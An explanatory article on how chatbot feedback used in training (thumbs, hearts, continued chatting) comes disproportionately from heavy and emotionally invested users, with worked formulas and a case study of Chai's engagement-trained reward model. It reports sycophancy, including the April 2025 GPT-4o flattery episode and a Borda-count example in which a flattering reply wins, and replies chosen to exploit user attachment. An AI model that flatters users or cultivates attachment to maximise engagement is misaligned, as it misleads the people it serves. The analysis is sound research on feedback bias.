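# Overrepresentation of heavy and emotionally invested users in chatbot feedback

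## How user feedback enters chatbot training

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI train them partly on users' reactions. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two versions of a reply, or keep chatting. Developers turn these reactions into scores and train later versions of the model to score higher. Users differ widely in how much they chat and how often they react, so if a few of them do most of the rating, the model may learn mainly what those few prefer.

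Three claims each need their own evidence: that a small share of users does most of the chatting, that a small share supplies most of the feedback, and that this imbalance changes how the model behaves. People who chat all day may never rate a response, and lopsided ratings may have little effect on the model if developers give them little weight.

### From a click to a changed model

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, is trained in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. The resulting model can extend a text but makes a poor assistant, which post-training corrects. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does post-training. Engineers first fine-tune the model on good replies written by people or other models. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes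 replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training program makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. The score is called the reward signal, and it usually combines several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to its reward signal in the April 2025 update that caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users.

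Users don't see the replies a model writes during training, so they can't rate them. Developers instead use a reward model, a second model trained on past feedback to predict how well users would receive a new reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta for one kind of reaction. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart, and about one reply in a thousand receives one. The Meta team assembled a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts were so rare, the team raised their share of the data to 10 percent. At the natural rate, it would take about 100 million replies to collect 100,000 hearts.

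The reward model reads a conversation and gives a probability p that the last reply will earn a heart. Training adjusts it to shrink the average, over all the labelled replies, of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label, 1 or 0. The average runs over replies and not over people. Unless the developer steps in, someone with fifty hearts in the data contributes fifty terms to the sum and someone with one heart contributes one. A contented user who never touches the heart appears only as a run of zeros, exactly like a user who disliked everything.

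Han and colleagues then had a larger model write four candidate replies to each prompt, picked the one with the best score and trained the model toward it. Other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the chatbot. When the team tested all three versions with real users, the one with a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7 percent more hearts than the one with a weight of 0, and the one with a weight of 0.3 drew 28 percent more. Developers can then use reactions to a new model to train its successor.

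Some developers label replies as good or bad directly instead of using a reward model. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search chat logs for messages in which users showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction and to summarize what each user seemed to prefer. In one version of the method, GPT-4 then wrote a better reply, and the rejected and improved replies went directly into training as a pair.

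Besides training models on feedback, companies use it to decide which ones to release. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in a live test and compares thumbs ratings, choices between paired replies and patterns of use. Meta's reward model can help assess a new version before any users try it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it, along with other checks, to block releases that would please users less. The same enthusiasts can therefore influence a chatbot twice, first when their reactions train the model and again when their reactions help determine which version is released.

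The Meta test shows that such a choice may rest on few reactions. With a million prompts per version, a rise from 0.1 to 0.128 percent means about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues also treated every prompt as an independent trial, although one person may send many prompts and react to them similarly. The smaller gain, about 97 hearts, is therefore less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests.

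### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up, a star rating or a choice between two replies. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer treats as a rating, such as continuing the conversation, asking for a new reply or coming back the next day. Companies collect both. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes one model that predicts whether a user will give a thumbs up and another that predicts whether the user will keep chatting. The heart reaction is explicit feedback because a user has to hold a finger on the reply and choose the heart, although Han and colleagues call it implicit.

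Explicit and implicit feedback are less separate in practice than in definition. Han and colleagues preferred hearts, an explicit signal, to thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention, an implicit one. When the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs up.

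Implicit feedback is plentiful because users give it without any extra effort, but this also makes it hard to interpret. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Conversations in which the developers sounded frustrated lasted about ten turns, compared with six for satisfied developers and four for neutral ones. A reward signal that counted continued chatting as approval would have scored the frustrated conversations highest. Continued chatting is more plausibly a sign of approval in a companion app, where people come for conversation, though they may also stay because leaving is hard.

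### Users set their own workload

Paid annotators rate as many replies as a company assigns them, but users decide for themselves how many to rate. The share of all training feedback that comes from a group of users therefore depends on how many people are in the group, how many messages each one sends, and how often each one rates a reply.

In a hypothetical service with 100 users, five send 200 messages a month and the other 95 send ten each. The five account for 51 percent of the messages. If everyone rates one reply in a hundred, they also supply 51 percent of the ratings. If the five instead rate four replies in a hundred and the others still rate one, the five supply 81 percent of the ratings. If the five rate only one in a thousand, they supply less than 10 percent. Estimating heavy users' share of feedback therefore requires data on how often users rate replies as well as how much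 they use the service.

There is little direct evidence on how often frequent users rate chatbot responses. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings. The association was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the sample leaned toward people who had already submitted feedback, so it does not represent any wider population. The association would also appear if daily users rated at the same rate per message as everyone else, since sending more messages gives them more chances to have rated at least once.

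### How rare feedback is, and where it appears

Chat logs give firmer numbers, but these depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Besides pressing buttons, users comment on replies in the conversation, for example by writing "that's wrong", thanking the chatbot or rephrasing their question. Researchers often class such remarks as implicit feedback because the user is talking to the chatbot rather than filling in a rating. Some of them are deliberate judgments, however, so the remarks are best treated separately from both button presses and behaviour that includes no comment.

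In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) searched by hand for written feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 75 conversations from that collection and 34 from another, WildChat. Shi and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to label WildChat conversations. For feedback buttons, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted signs of displeasure in the logs of a large Chinese assistant, whose users had volunteered their data.

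| Study | What counted | Sample | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Heart on a reply | Meta AI traffic | About 0.1% of replies |
| Hong and colleagues | Dislike button | 40,000 sessions | 65 dislikes (0.16%) |
| Nam and colleagues | Thumbs up or down | About 36,000 turns | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Shi and colleagues | Written remarks, found by GPT-4 | 148,715 conversations of several turns | 12.8% of conversations |
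| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Written remarks, found by hand | 223 conversations of several turns | 77 conversations (35%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Written remarks, every later message labelled by hand | 109 conversations | Over half of later user messages |

Chatbot users respond in words far more often than they press feedback buttons. In the 40,000 sessions that Hong and colleagues examined, users repeated a request 10,337 times and pressed dislike 65 times, or about 159 repeats for every dislike. Their explanation is that pressing the button does almost nothing for the task at hand, whereas asking again might help. Differences between studies in their counts of written remarks have more to do with method. Some studies count conversations and others count messages, and automatic labelling can miss many remarks. One labeller that Liu and colleagues tested found only 36 percent of the remarks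 they had marked by hand.

Users comment on the chatbot's replies more often as a conversation goes on. In Liu and colleagues' LMSYS sample, which excludes one faulty conversation, 43 of 74 users commented on the previous reply in their second message, and 26 of the 32 who sent a third message did so in that one. In WildChat the figures were 30 of 34 and then 24 of 30. People who stay longer so supply more written feedback, both because they send more messages and because a larger share of those messages contains a judgment. The samples are small, and neither collection resembles a companion app. LMSYS users came largely to compare models, and WildChat users got free access in return for sharing their logs.

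Most of the remarks are complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found nine positive cases among 101, and Shi and colleagues warn that their own data overrepresent dissatisfied users. Liu and colleagues found that praise tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic than average, often because the user was pleased that the model had not refused. When they trained small models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those that users had complained about, the results were mixed. With the LMSYS data, one model's score on an easier test stayed at 6.09, while its score on a harder one fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

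People who are annoyed enough to ask a chatbot again seldom explain what went wrong. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies four barriers from the answers of 16 people, 11 of them experienced in using chatbots for complex work. The chatbot strays from the goal, and the user tires of restating it (common ground). Checking whether a correction has worked takes too much effort (verifiability). Users know that a reply is off but cannot say what is wrong with it (communication), or they give too little detail, such as a bare "try again" (informativeness). "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one participant said. Several of the inexperienced users had not realised that they could give feedback at all. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, this was also the most common reason among the 78 respondents who had never used ChatGPT's feedback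 features.

This is partly a matter of design. Sharma and colleagues built a chat window with aids such as comments on a marked passage and a side panel that helps users make a vague complaint more specific. In a trial, 20 participants gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. But as long as feedback takes effort, it will come disproportionately from people willing to make that effort. We can't tell from 16 interviews whether these are the people who care most about the conversation or just those who know where the feedback button is.

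### Heavy users and emotionally invested users

Heavy users send far more messages or spend far more hours with a chatbot than the typical user, whatever the purpose. Emotionally invested users rely on a chatbot for companionship or emotional support, which researchers call affective use, as opposed to use for a task. The two groups partly overlap, because companionship takes time.

Google's developers used a chatbot frequently without any sign of emotional reliance. Those sampled by Nam and colleagues sent about 97 messages each over nine weeks, asking about code. The cut-off for inclusion was ten messages, based on the median for the tool. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a bereavement for ten minutes each evening may send fewer messages than a student before an exam but depend on it far more. Most ChatGPT traffic is not openly emotional. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham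 and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent, with self-expression a small share. However, topics are an imperfect guide to motives, because a request for practical advice can come from someone who mainly wants company.

Emotionally invested users could supply a large share of feedback without being heavy users, if they rate more of the replies they receive. The pattern of hearts at Meta is consistent with this. Han and colleagues found them clustered in conversations that they label "AI bonding", in recommendations and in personal writing, often when users were saying goodbye. But hearts express affection, so they are likely to appear where people feel it. People working on software used the thumbs buttons in Google's coding assistant on 0.6 percent of turns, six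 times the rate of hearts at Meta.

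## Before chatbots, a few active users supplied most ratings

Participation has long been uneven on websites that rely on users for posts, reviews and votes. By 2006 web designers had a rule of thumb for this, the 1% rule: 1 percent of an online community's members produce most of the content, 9 percent contribute occasionally and 90 percent only read. In *Participation Inequality* (2006), the web usability consultant Jakob Nielsen warned that a company that relies on online posts for customer feedback will "almost always hear from the same 1% of users", who very probably differ from the silent majority.

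### From posts to votes

Few researchers had tested the 1% rule before *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014), which counted 578,349 posts on four support forums. The most active 1 percent of members wrote 59 percent of the posts on each of the forums for problem drinking and depression, 63 percent on the one for panic disorder and 75 percent on the one for quitting smoking. The combined figure was 74 percent, which mostly reflects the smoking forum because it had 89 percent of all the posts. Only 19 percent of members had ever posted.

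The members who posted also differed from those who only read. Van Mierlo cites earlier research on the panic forum, which found that people with more intense symptoms used the support group more often. Members who only read completed more sessions of the site's therapy programme than members who posted. Adjusting the forum based on its posts would have favoured people in greater distress over people who were doing more of the treatment.

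*Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper, 2015) measured what fraction of active users produces half of all content. Baeza-Yates calls the imbalance "activity bias."

| Site | What counted | Period | Active users who produced half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (New Orleans) | Posts on other users' pages | 3 years | 6.8% |
| Twitter | Tweets | 1 week | 5.8% |
| Twitter | Tweets | 3 months | 2.4% |
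| Amazon | Film reviews | 15 years | 4% |
| Amazon | Film reviews that at least one reader found helpful | 15 years | 2.5% |

These percentages leave out the accounts that posted nothing, which on Twitter were 71 percent of the total over the three months. Fewer than 1 percent of all accounts therefore wrote half the tweets. The percentages also depend on the length of the period. Extending it from one week to three months tripled the number of active users, because it included more occasional users, but the group that wrote half the tweets grew only from about 232,000 to 294,000 people. A percentage from one week of data therefore can't be compared directly with one from a year.

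The most active users were largely the same people over time. On Twitter, 83 percent of the first week's top group were still in it after three weeks, and on Facebook, 72 percent of the first year's top group remained after three years. A developer who collects new feedback every few weeks may therefore hear mostly from the same people each time. The Amazon figures need added caution because some prolific reviewers may have been paid. Amazon began a campaign against paid fake reviews in 2015.

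Votes on Essembly, a political discussion site where members voted on each other's statements, were spread very unevenly across users, even though voting takes less effort than writing a post. Hogg and Szabo (2008), in *Diversity of Online Community Activities*, analysed 1.3 million votes from the site's first 16 months. Most of the site's 15,424 users were active for less than a day, and the 4,762 who stayed longer cast most of the votes.

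Hogg and Szabo traced the imbalance to differences in how long people kept using the site and how often they acted during that time. The two were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so a few people happened to be high on both and had very high totals. How often people acted followed a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.70. This implies that about 2 percent of users act at least 30 times as often as the median user. If everyone had stayed equally long, the busiest 2 percent would have supplied about 36 percent of the activity.

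A few users can account for a larger share of ratings than of conversation. *Social Support Patterns of Middle-Aged and Older Adults* followed 35 people who used an exercise app for 12 weeks. Four of them gave 73 percent of the likes and wrote 51 percent of the comments. The median participant gave two likes, while one participant gave 986. In a group this small, however, one enthusiast can change the percentages a great deal.

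On Digg, a news site, users' votes determined what everybody saw, because stories with enough support moved to the front page. *Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network* (2009) reports that only 22.5 percent of the users it examined had voted on stories, and that the top 100 users voted the most and got the most stories promoted. The finding about promotion is partly circular, since Digg ranked users by how many of their stories had reached the front page. Even among the 1,020 top-ranked users, 3 percent had submitted 35 percent of the group's front-page stories, according to *Social Networks and Social Information Filtering on Digg*.

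### What recommender systems learn from active users

Long before chatbots, recommender systems, which suggest products, films or songs, were training on ratings that came mostly from a few active users. Many use collaborative filtering, which bases a person's suggestions on the choices of people with similar histories. Someone who rates a thousand films can therefore affect what strangers see.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, tested four recommendation methods on three sets of Amazon shopping data and found that the most active 5 percent of users got much better recommendations than everyone else. They attributed this to active users contributing more training data, which may leave a system "biased towards or even dominated by" them. The survey *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) reached the same conclusion from a similar comparison. Xuan, Sanderson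 and colleagues (2023), in *On User-side Fairness in Negative Sampling for Recommender Systems*, also found that active users got better recommendations, and that the size of the gap depended on how unevenly users had contributed.

Better recommendations for active users are weak evidence that those users dominate a system. A shop with records of a hundred purchases by one customer can predict the next one better than a shop with records of five, even if those purchases never affect anyone else's suggestions. The results also depend on how researchers separate active from inactive users. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) repeated a study of this kind and found that this choice greatly affected how well a proposed remedy worked.

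Wine ratings provide more direct evidence of influence. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) examined a system that advises each person using the ratings of the five people with the most similar tastes, and calculated how much weight each rater had in the advice given to others. Professional critics had an average weight of 5.54 and amateurs 0.47, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1, because the critics had rated many more wines. An amateur whose taste would have made them an excellent guide had little influence if they had rated only a few wines. The extra influence in this case went to experts, which may well have improved the advice.

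*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which people's tastes change in response to what the system shows them. In the model, more frequent users tend to shift other people's preferences through the system. The result is theoretical and doesn't include an estimate of the effect's size on a real site.

But active users don't all want the same thing. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) divided users by how active they were and how much they preferred popular items. On Gowalla, a location-sharing network, active users with mainstream tastes supplied 41 percent of interactions and active users with niche tastes supplied 39 percent. The paper proposes giving the second group more weight so that popular items don't crowd out everything else. Heavy users of a chatbot pull a shared model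 in one direction only to the extent that their preferences overlap. Programmers and people seeking company could both be heavy users, and their effects on the model could partly cancel out.

Frequent users are also more likely to take part in the live tests that companies run before a release. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit every day while the rest have a 50 percent chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test catches all 100 daily users and about 50 of the others, so daily users make up two thirds of the sample. In general, someone who visits with probability q each day has a probability of

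1 − (1 − q)^k

of appearing in a test that lasts k days. A person who visits about once a month has only a 21 percent chance of appearing in a one-week test. Wang and colleagues show that doubling the length of a test typically only halves the bias. The bias arises even if the company counts each participant once, because many light users never enter the sample.

### Calculating a group's share of feedback

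A short formula gives any group's share of a chatbot's feedback. If p is the group's share of the population, m the number of messages each member sends and r the number of ratings each member gives per message, the group's feedback share is

p·m·r / (sum of p·m·r over all groups).

Suppose that 2 percent of users send 10 times as many messages as everyone else and rate their replies 3 times as often. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any chatbot's data, although the resulting ratio of 30 to 1 has a precedent in the activity of Essembly's users. (Researchers have since measured how unevenly people use chatbots.) Setting m and r to 1 for ordinary users gives

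(0.02 × 10 × 3) / (0.02 × 10 × 3 + 0.98 × 1 × 1) = 0.60 / 1.58 ≈ 38 percent.

If the same 2 percent rate at the ordinary rate, the numerator falls to 0.20 and the share to 17 percent.

The next step is to ask when the 2 percent get their way. Suppose they like a certain kind of reply by an amount a, everyone else dislikes it by an amount b, and training averages these scores over all ratings. The reply comes out ahead if 0.60a is greater than 0.98b, or in other words if

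a/b > 0.98 / 0.60 ≈ 1.63.

With one vote per person, the condition is 0.02a > 0.98b, so a/b must exceed 49. The small group then prevails only if it likes a reply more than 49 times as much as the majority dislikes it. Under pooled training, it only has to like the reply somewhat more than the majority dislikes it. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 30 because each heavy user gives 30 ratings for every one from an ordinary user. At the ordinary rating rate, the threshold is 4.9.

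The calculation assumes that people who dislike a reply give it a low rating. Meta's hearts don't allow low ratings, so a style that a few people heart often can score higher on that measure than one that everybody finds useful but nobody hearts. Other parts of the reward signal may still favour the useful style.

Concentration also reduces the number of independent opinions in a dataset. If n is the number of ratings from each user, the effective number of users is

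(Σn)² / Σn².

The formula gives the number of equally weighted people whose average opinion would be as uncertain as the pooled average, on the assumption that each person's ratings all repeat one opinion. If everyone gives the same number of ratings, it equals the actual number of users. If two out of 100 users give 30 ratings each and the other 98 give one, there are 158 ratings in all, and the effective number is

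158² / (2 × 30² + 98 × 1²) = 24,964 / 1,898 ≈ 13.

The dataset thus has 100 contributors but is about as reliable as one with 13. If the two enthusiasts gave 300 ratings each, the effective number would drop below three. One person's ratings of different replies each add some information, so the true figure lies between the effective number and the number of ratings.

For a large chatbot, this loss of precision matters less than the overrepresentation of the most active users' opinions. A million users with the same pattern of ratings would have an effective number of about 130,000, enough to make random error small. The most active 2 percent would still supply 38 percent of the feedback, and collecting more data in the same way would not reduce that share.

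### Pooled comparisons work like an election

Developers often ask people to choose between two replies instead of scoring one. They then train a reward model that gives each reply a score u and treats the probability that someone prefers reply a to reply b as

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Training finds the scores that best fit the observed choices. It assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences and departs from them only at random. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what happens when people's preferences differ and the reward model has no information about who made each choice. They call such missing information hidden context.

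They proved that the reward model then ranks replies by a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. In their version, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a randomly chosen reply from the set. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between random pairs of replies.

A Borda count does not directly measure how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions, most of them from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, mildly bores the majority but is extremely valuable to the minority. Including it would give students a higher average benefit, but counting choices favours leaving it out because most choices go against it. No training method can always recover the average benefit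 from choices alone, since a choice shows which reply someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this insensitivity can also be useful, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The threshold of 1.63 therefore applies only when ratings record strength of feeling. In a choice between two replies, a group with 38 percent of the comparisons loses to a united majority with 62 percent, however strongly its members feel. With three replies, the smaller group can win. Suppose a chatbot can respond to someone's business plan with flattery, blunt criticism or evasion. The heavy users prefer flattery, then evasion, then criticism. Everyone else prefers criticism, then flattery, then evasion.

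| Reply | Borda count, pooled comparisons (heavy users 38%) | Borda count, one vote per person (heavy users 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Blunt | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Evasive | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The flattering reply wins the pooled count even though the blunt one wins 62 percent of the comparisons between the two. This happens because everyone ranks the flattering reply first or second, while the heavy users rank the blunt one last. In this example, heavy users must supply just over a third of the comparisons for the flattering reply to win, so 38 percent is enough and 17 percent is not. If the developer never offers the evasive reply, the blunt one wins, so the outcome depends on which replies the developer chooses to compare as well as on who compares them.

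The theorem counts comparisons rather than people, so someone who makes 30 comparisons has the same weight as 30 people who make one each, and the reward model can't distinguish the two cases. In the example with 100 users, the two enthusiasts made 60 of the 158 comparisons. A developer who wants a per-user cap, a limit on how many of one person's ratings count in training, has to record who gave each rating.

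Extra ballots also increase the benefit of voting dishonestly, which can get voters a result they prefer under a Borda count. If the heavy users really preferred bluntness to evasion, bluntness would win the pooled count when they voted honestly, but flattery would win if they pretended to prefer evasion. Few people chatting with a bot are likely to plan their ratings this way, but an organised group could.

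Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on real reward models. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpful replies and half reward harmless ones, with no labels to show the reward model which was which. They then tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher in 52 percent of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness data in 4 percent, and one trained on both in 25 percent. The mix of opinions in a dataset can therefore change which replies a reward model scores higher. However, the experiment varied the instructions that raters followed and did not test the effect of some people rating far more often than others.

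A voter who stuffs 30 ballots into a box affects one contest 30 times, but a chatbot user's 30 comparisons usually concern 30 different prompts. Those comparisons affect other people only if the reward model generalizes from them, for example by generally scoring warm replies higher. Because the reward model's input includes the conversation, it can learn to favor warmth when someone is lonely and give it little weight when someone wants code. The preferences of emotionally invested users would then mainly affect replies in conversations like their own, including those of people who turn to a chatbot for comfort once and never rate anything.

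## A companion app trains on continued conversation, 2022 to 2023

Almost everyone on a companion app is there for the conversation, so there are few programmers or students whose feedback could offset that of emotionally invested users. The best-documented early case is Chai, an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai Research, the app's maker, trained a reward model on whether people kept talking.

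Every chatbot reply produced a label under Chai's main signal, so the number of ratings per message (r in the formula for feedback share) was the same for all users. Heavy users therefore supplied a large share of the feedback by chatting more, whether or not they ever rated anything.

### How Chai turned conversations into labels

The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made its replies bland. The reward model was GPT-2, which is much smaller. Both models are long obsolete, but the design would work with any chatbot, and Meta later trained on a similar signal.

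Paid annotators are expensive and find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is, so Chai took its labels from users' behaviour. Its dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A conversation with 40 chatbot replies appeared 40 times, cut off at a different reply each time. For each partial conversation, Chai recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a new version of the reply, and any star rating.

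Irvine and colleagues tried three kinds of label:

- **Continuation:** a reply is a success if the user sends at least K more messages. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation is a failure. With K = 2, the last two are.
- **Retry:** a reply is a success unless the user asks for a new one.
- **Star rating:** a reply is a success if the user gives it at least a certain number of stars, out of four. The app asked for a rating on 5 percent of replies.

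Chai had far more data from implicit signals (continuation and retries) than from star ratings. Chai Research reports on its blog that the app served over 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20 percent of them, edited 3 percent and rated 1 percent.

The reward model took the latest part of a conversation as input (about 200 words in later versions) and estimated the probability that the last reply would be a success. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot generated four replies and the app displayed the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged and can only pick from replies it might already have given. Irvine and colleagues regarded it as a first step toward reinforcement learning and planned to keep retraining both models on the latest conversations, a cycle they called a "data fly-wheel".

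### Longer conversations and more returning users

Chai tested its reward models on live users. In quick tests, which usually lasted twelve hours, it randomly assigned new and existing users to a chatbot with or without a reward model and compared the average length of their conversations. The better versions went on to a thirty-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group, which measured how many were still active on day 30.

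Irvine and colleagues reported gains in conversation length of up to 70 percent. Most of the individual results were smaller and depended heavily on the amount of data. A reward model trained on 125,000 rows lengthened conversations by 9 percent, and one trained on 24 million rows by 50 percent. Ten times as many rows added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. Such results give a company good reason to collect as many rows as it can, and the people who chat most produce the most rows.

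One thirty-day test compared the two implicit labels, separately and together. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

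These are relative changes, so if 100 of every 1,000 newcomers would have stayed without a reward model, about 130 would have stayed with the combined label. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the combined label may be no better than the retry label alone. Its larger advantage over the continuation label is unlikely to be due to chance.

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but increased return visits the least. This may be because retries separate good replies from bad ones throughout a conversation, whereas the continuation label only separates the last replies from the earlier ones. Conversation length also depends on more than the replies' content. When Chai added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3 percent shorter.

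Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84.3 percent of the replies they rated and one star to 1.6 percent. A reward model that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones.

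The high ratings partly reflect which users stayed long enough to give them. If the app chose at random which replies to ask about, a user who left after five replies had a 77 percent chance of never seeing a rating request, while a user who received a thousand replies would have seen about 50.

### What one row per reply implies

Irvine and colleagues counted the messages in 531,044 conversations on the app on 25 October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2 percent had more than 500, and 0.1 percent had more than 5,000. In a typical thousand of these conversations:

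- The shorter 500 contain at most 500 × 10 = 5,000 messages, or 5 per average conversation.
- The longest 12 contain at least 11 × 500 + 1 × 5,000 = 10,500 messages, or 10.5 per average conversation.

Twelve conversations therefore contain more than twice as many messages as 500 others. The chatbot writes roughly half the messages in any conversation, and each of those becomes one row of training data, so the same ratio applies to the training data if it includes whole conversations.

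The long conversations' share of all messages is harder to determine, because the remaining 488 conversations could have anywhere from 11 to 500 messages each. If the number of conversations falls with length as a power law between the published figures, the longest 1.2 percent contain a little under half of all messages. This is a rough estimate based on three points.

Nearly every row from a long conversation is a success under the continuation label, because the number of failures is fixed at K however long the conversation lasts. If the chatbot replies n times, the share of successes is 1 − K/n. With K = 2, which worked better than K = 1:

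| Messages in the conversation | Replies from the chatbot | Successes | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 100 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 500 | 250 | 248 | 99.2% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,498 | 99.9% |

A dull or even upsetting reply in the middle of a 5,000-message conversation still counts as a success because the user carried on. Replies thus get credit for the user's attachment. This distorts the app's comparisons when devoted users receive a different style of reply. It would do no harm if it only raised the scores of all replies to devoted users equally, since the app compares four replies to the same message.

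Suppose devoted users answer 99 percent of a chatbot's replies and casual users answer 80 percent, whether or not the replies are affectionate. Each group receives half the replies in the training data, and 60 percent of the replies to devoted users are affectionate, compared with 20 percent of those to casual users. Users would then answer 94 percent of all affectionate replies and only 86 percent of the others. A reward model that could not tell the two groups apart would score affectionate replies higher, and the app would start to choose them for everyone.

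Chai's reward model could partly distinguish users because its input included the recent conversation. This limits the influence of long conversations, since a row changes a reward model only to the extent that the model's prediction was wrong. If the model predicts a 90 percent chance of success for every reply, its errors total 26.6 over a conversation of 500 messages and 2.1 over one of ten, a ratio of about 13 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 for rows. If it learns to predict 99.2 percent for the long conversation and 60 percent for the short one, the totals are 4.0 and 2.4. The heaviest users' share of rows therefore probably overstates their influence, by an amount that depends on how well the reward model distinguishes them from other users.

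### A limit in the evaluation but not in the training data

A handful of very long conversations could also skew Chai's measure of average conversation length, because the number of conversations with n messages fell roughly in proportion to n^−1.8. Irvine and colleagues attribute the problem to the curve's undefined variance, and they excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from the average. But with an exponent of −1.8, even the mean is infinite, so a sample's average tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

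They describe no similar limit on the training data, either per conversation or per user, and Chai Research's blog post mentions none. For a later dataset of 170 million rows, the post reports that the company would "simply sample these signals across different dates and different model types". Random sampling of this kind makes a dataset smaller without changing any user's expected share of it.

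The app limited people without a subscription to 70 messages a day, which also limited how many rows they could add to the training data. Subscribers had no such limit, so they could talk more and potentially have more influence over the reward model.

Conversations of more than 100 messages thus counted fully in training but were excluded from the measure of average length, so a reply that extended a conversation from 90 messages to 150 would have removed it from the average. The quick tests still favoured frequent users, because a twelve-hour test mostly includes people who open the app every day. Wang and colleagues had described this bias for websites.

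The thirty-day test avoided both problems because it followed new users and counted each of them once. More of them stayed when the chatbot used a reward model trained largely on long conversations. This is the best evidence against the idea that Chai's heavy users shifted the chatbot away from what others wanted. But the average does not show which new users stayed. The same increase could come from many people enjoying the chatbot slightly more or from a few becoming much more attached to it.

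Irvine and colleagues did not train a second reward model on an equal number of rows from each conversation, which would have shown how much the long ones mattered. Their length figures have other weaknesses for this purpose:

- **Conversations are not users.** One person can talk to several characters, and a heavy user may have many short conversations instead of one long one.
- **The figures come from a single day.** Writing 5,000 messages in a day would take one every 17 seconds around the clock, so the lengths almost certainly include messages from earlier days. A conversation that lasts for two months can appear in 60 daily counts, while one that lasts an afternoon appears in one. A daily count therefore makes long conversations look more common than they are among all those that users start.

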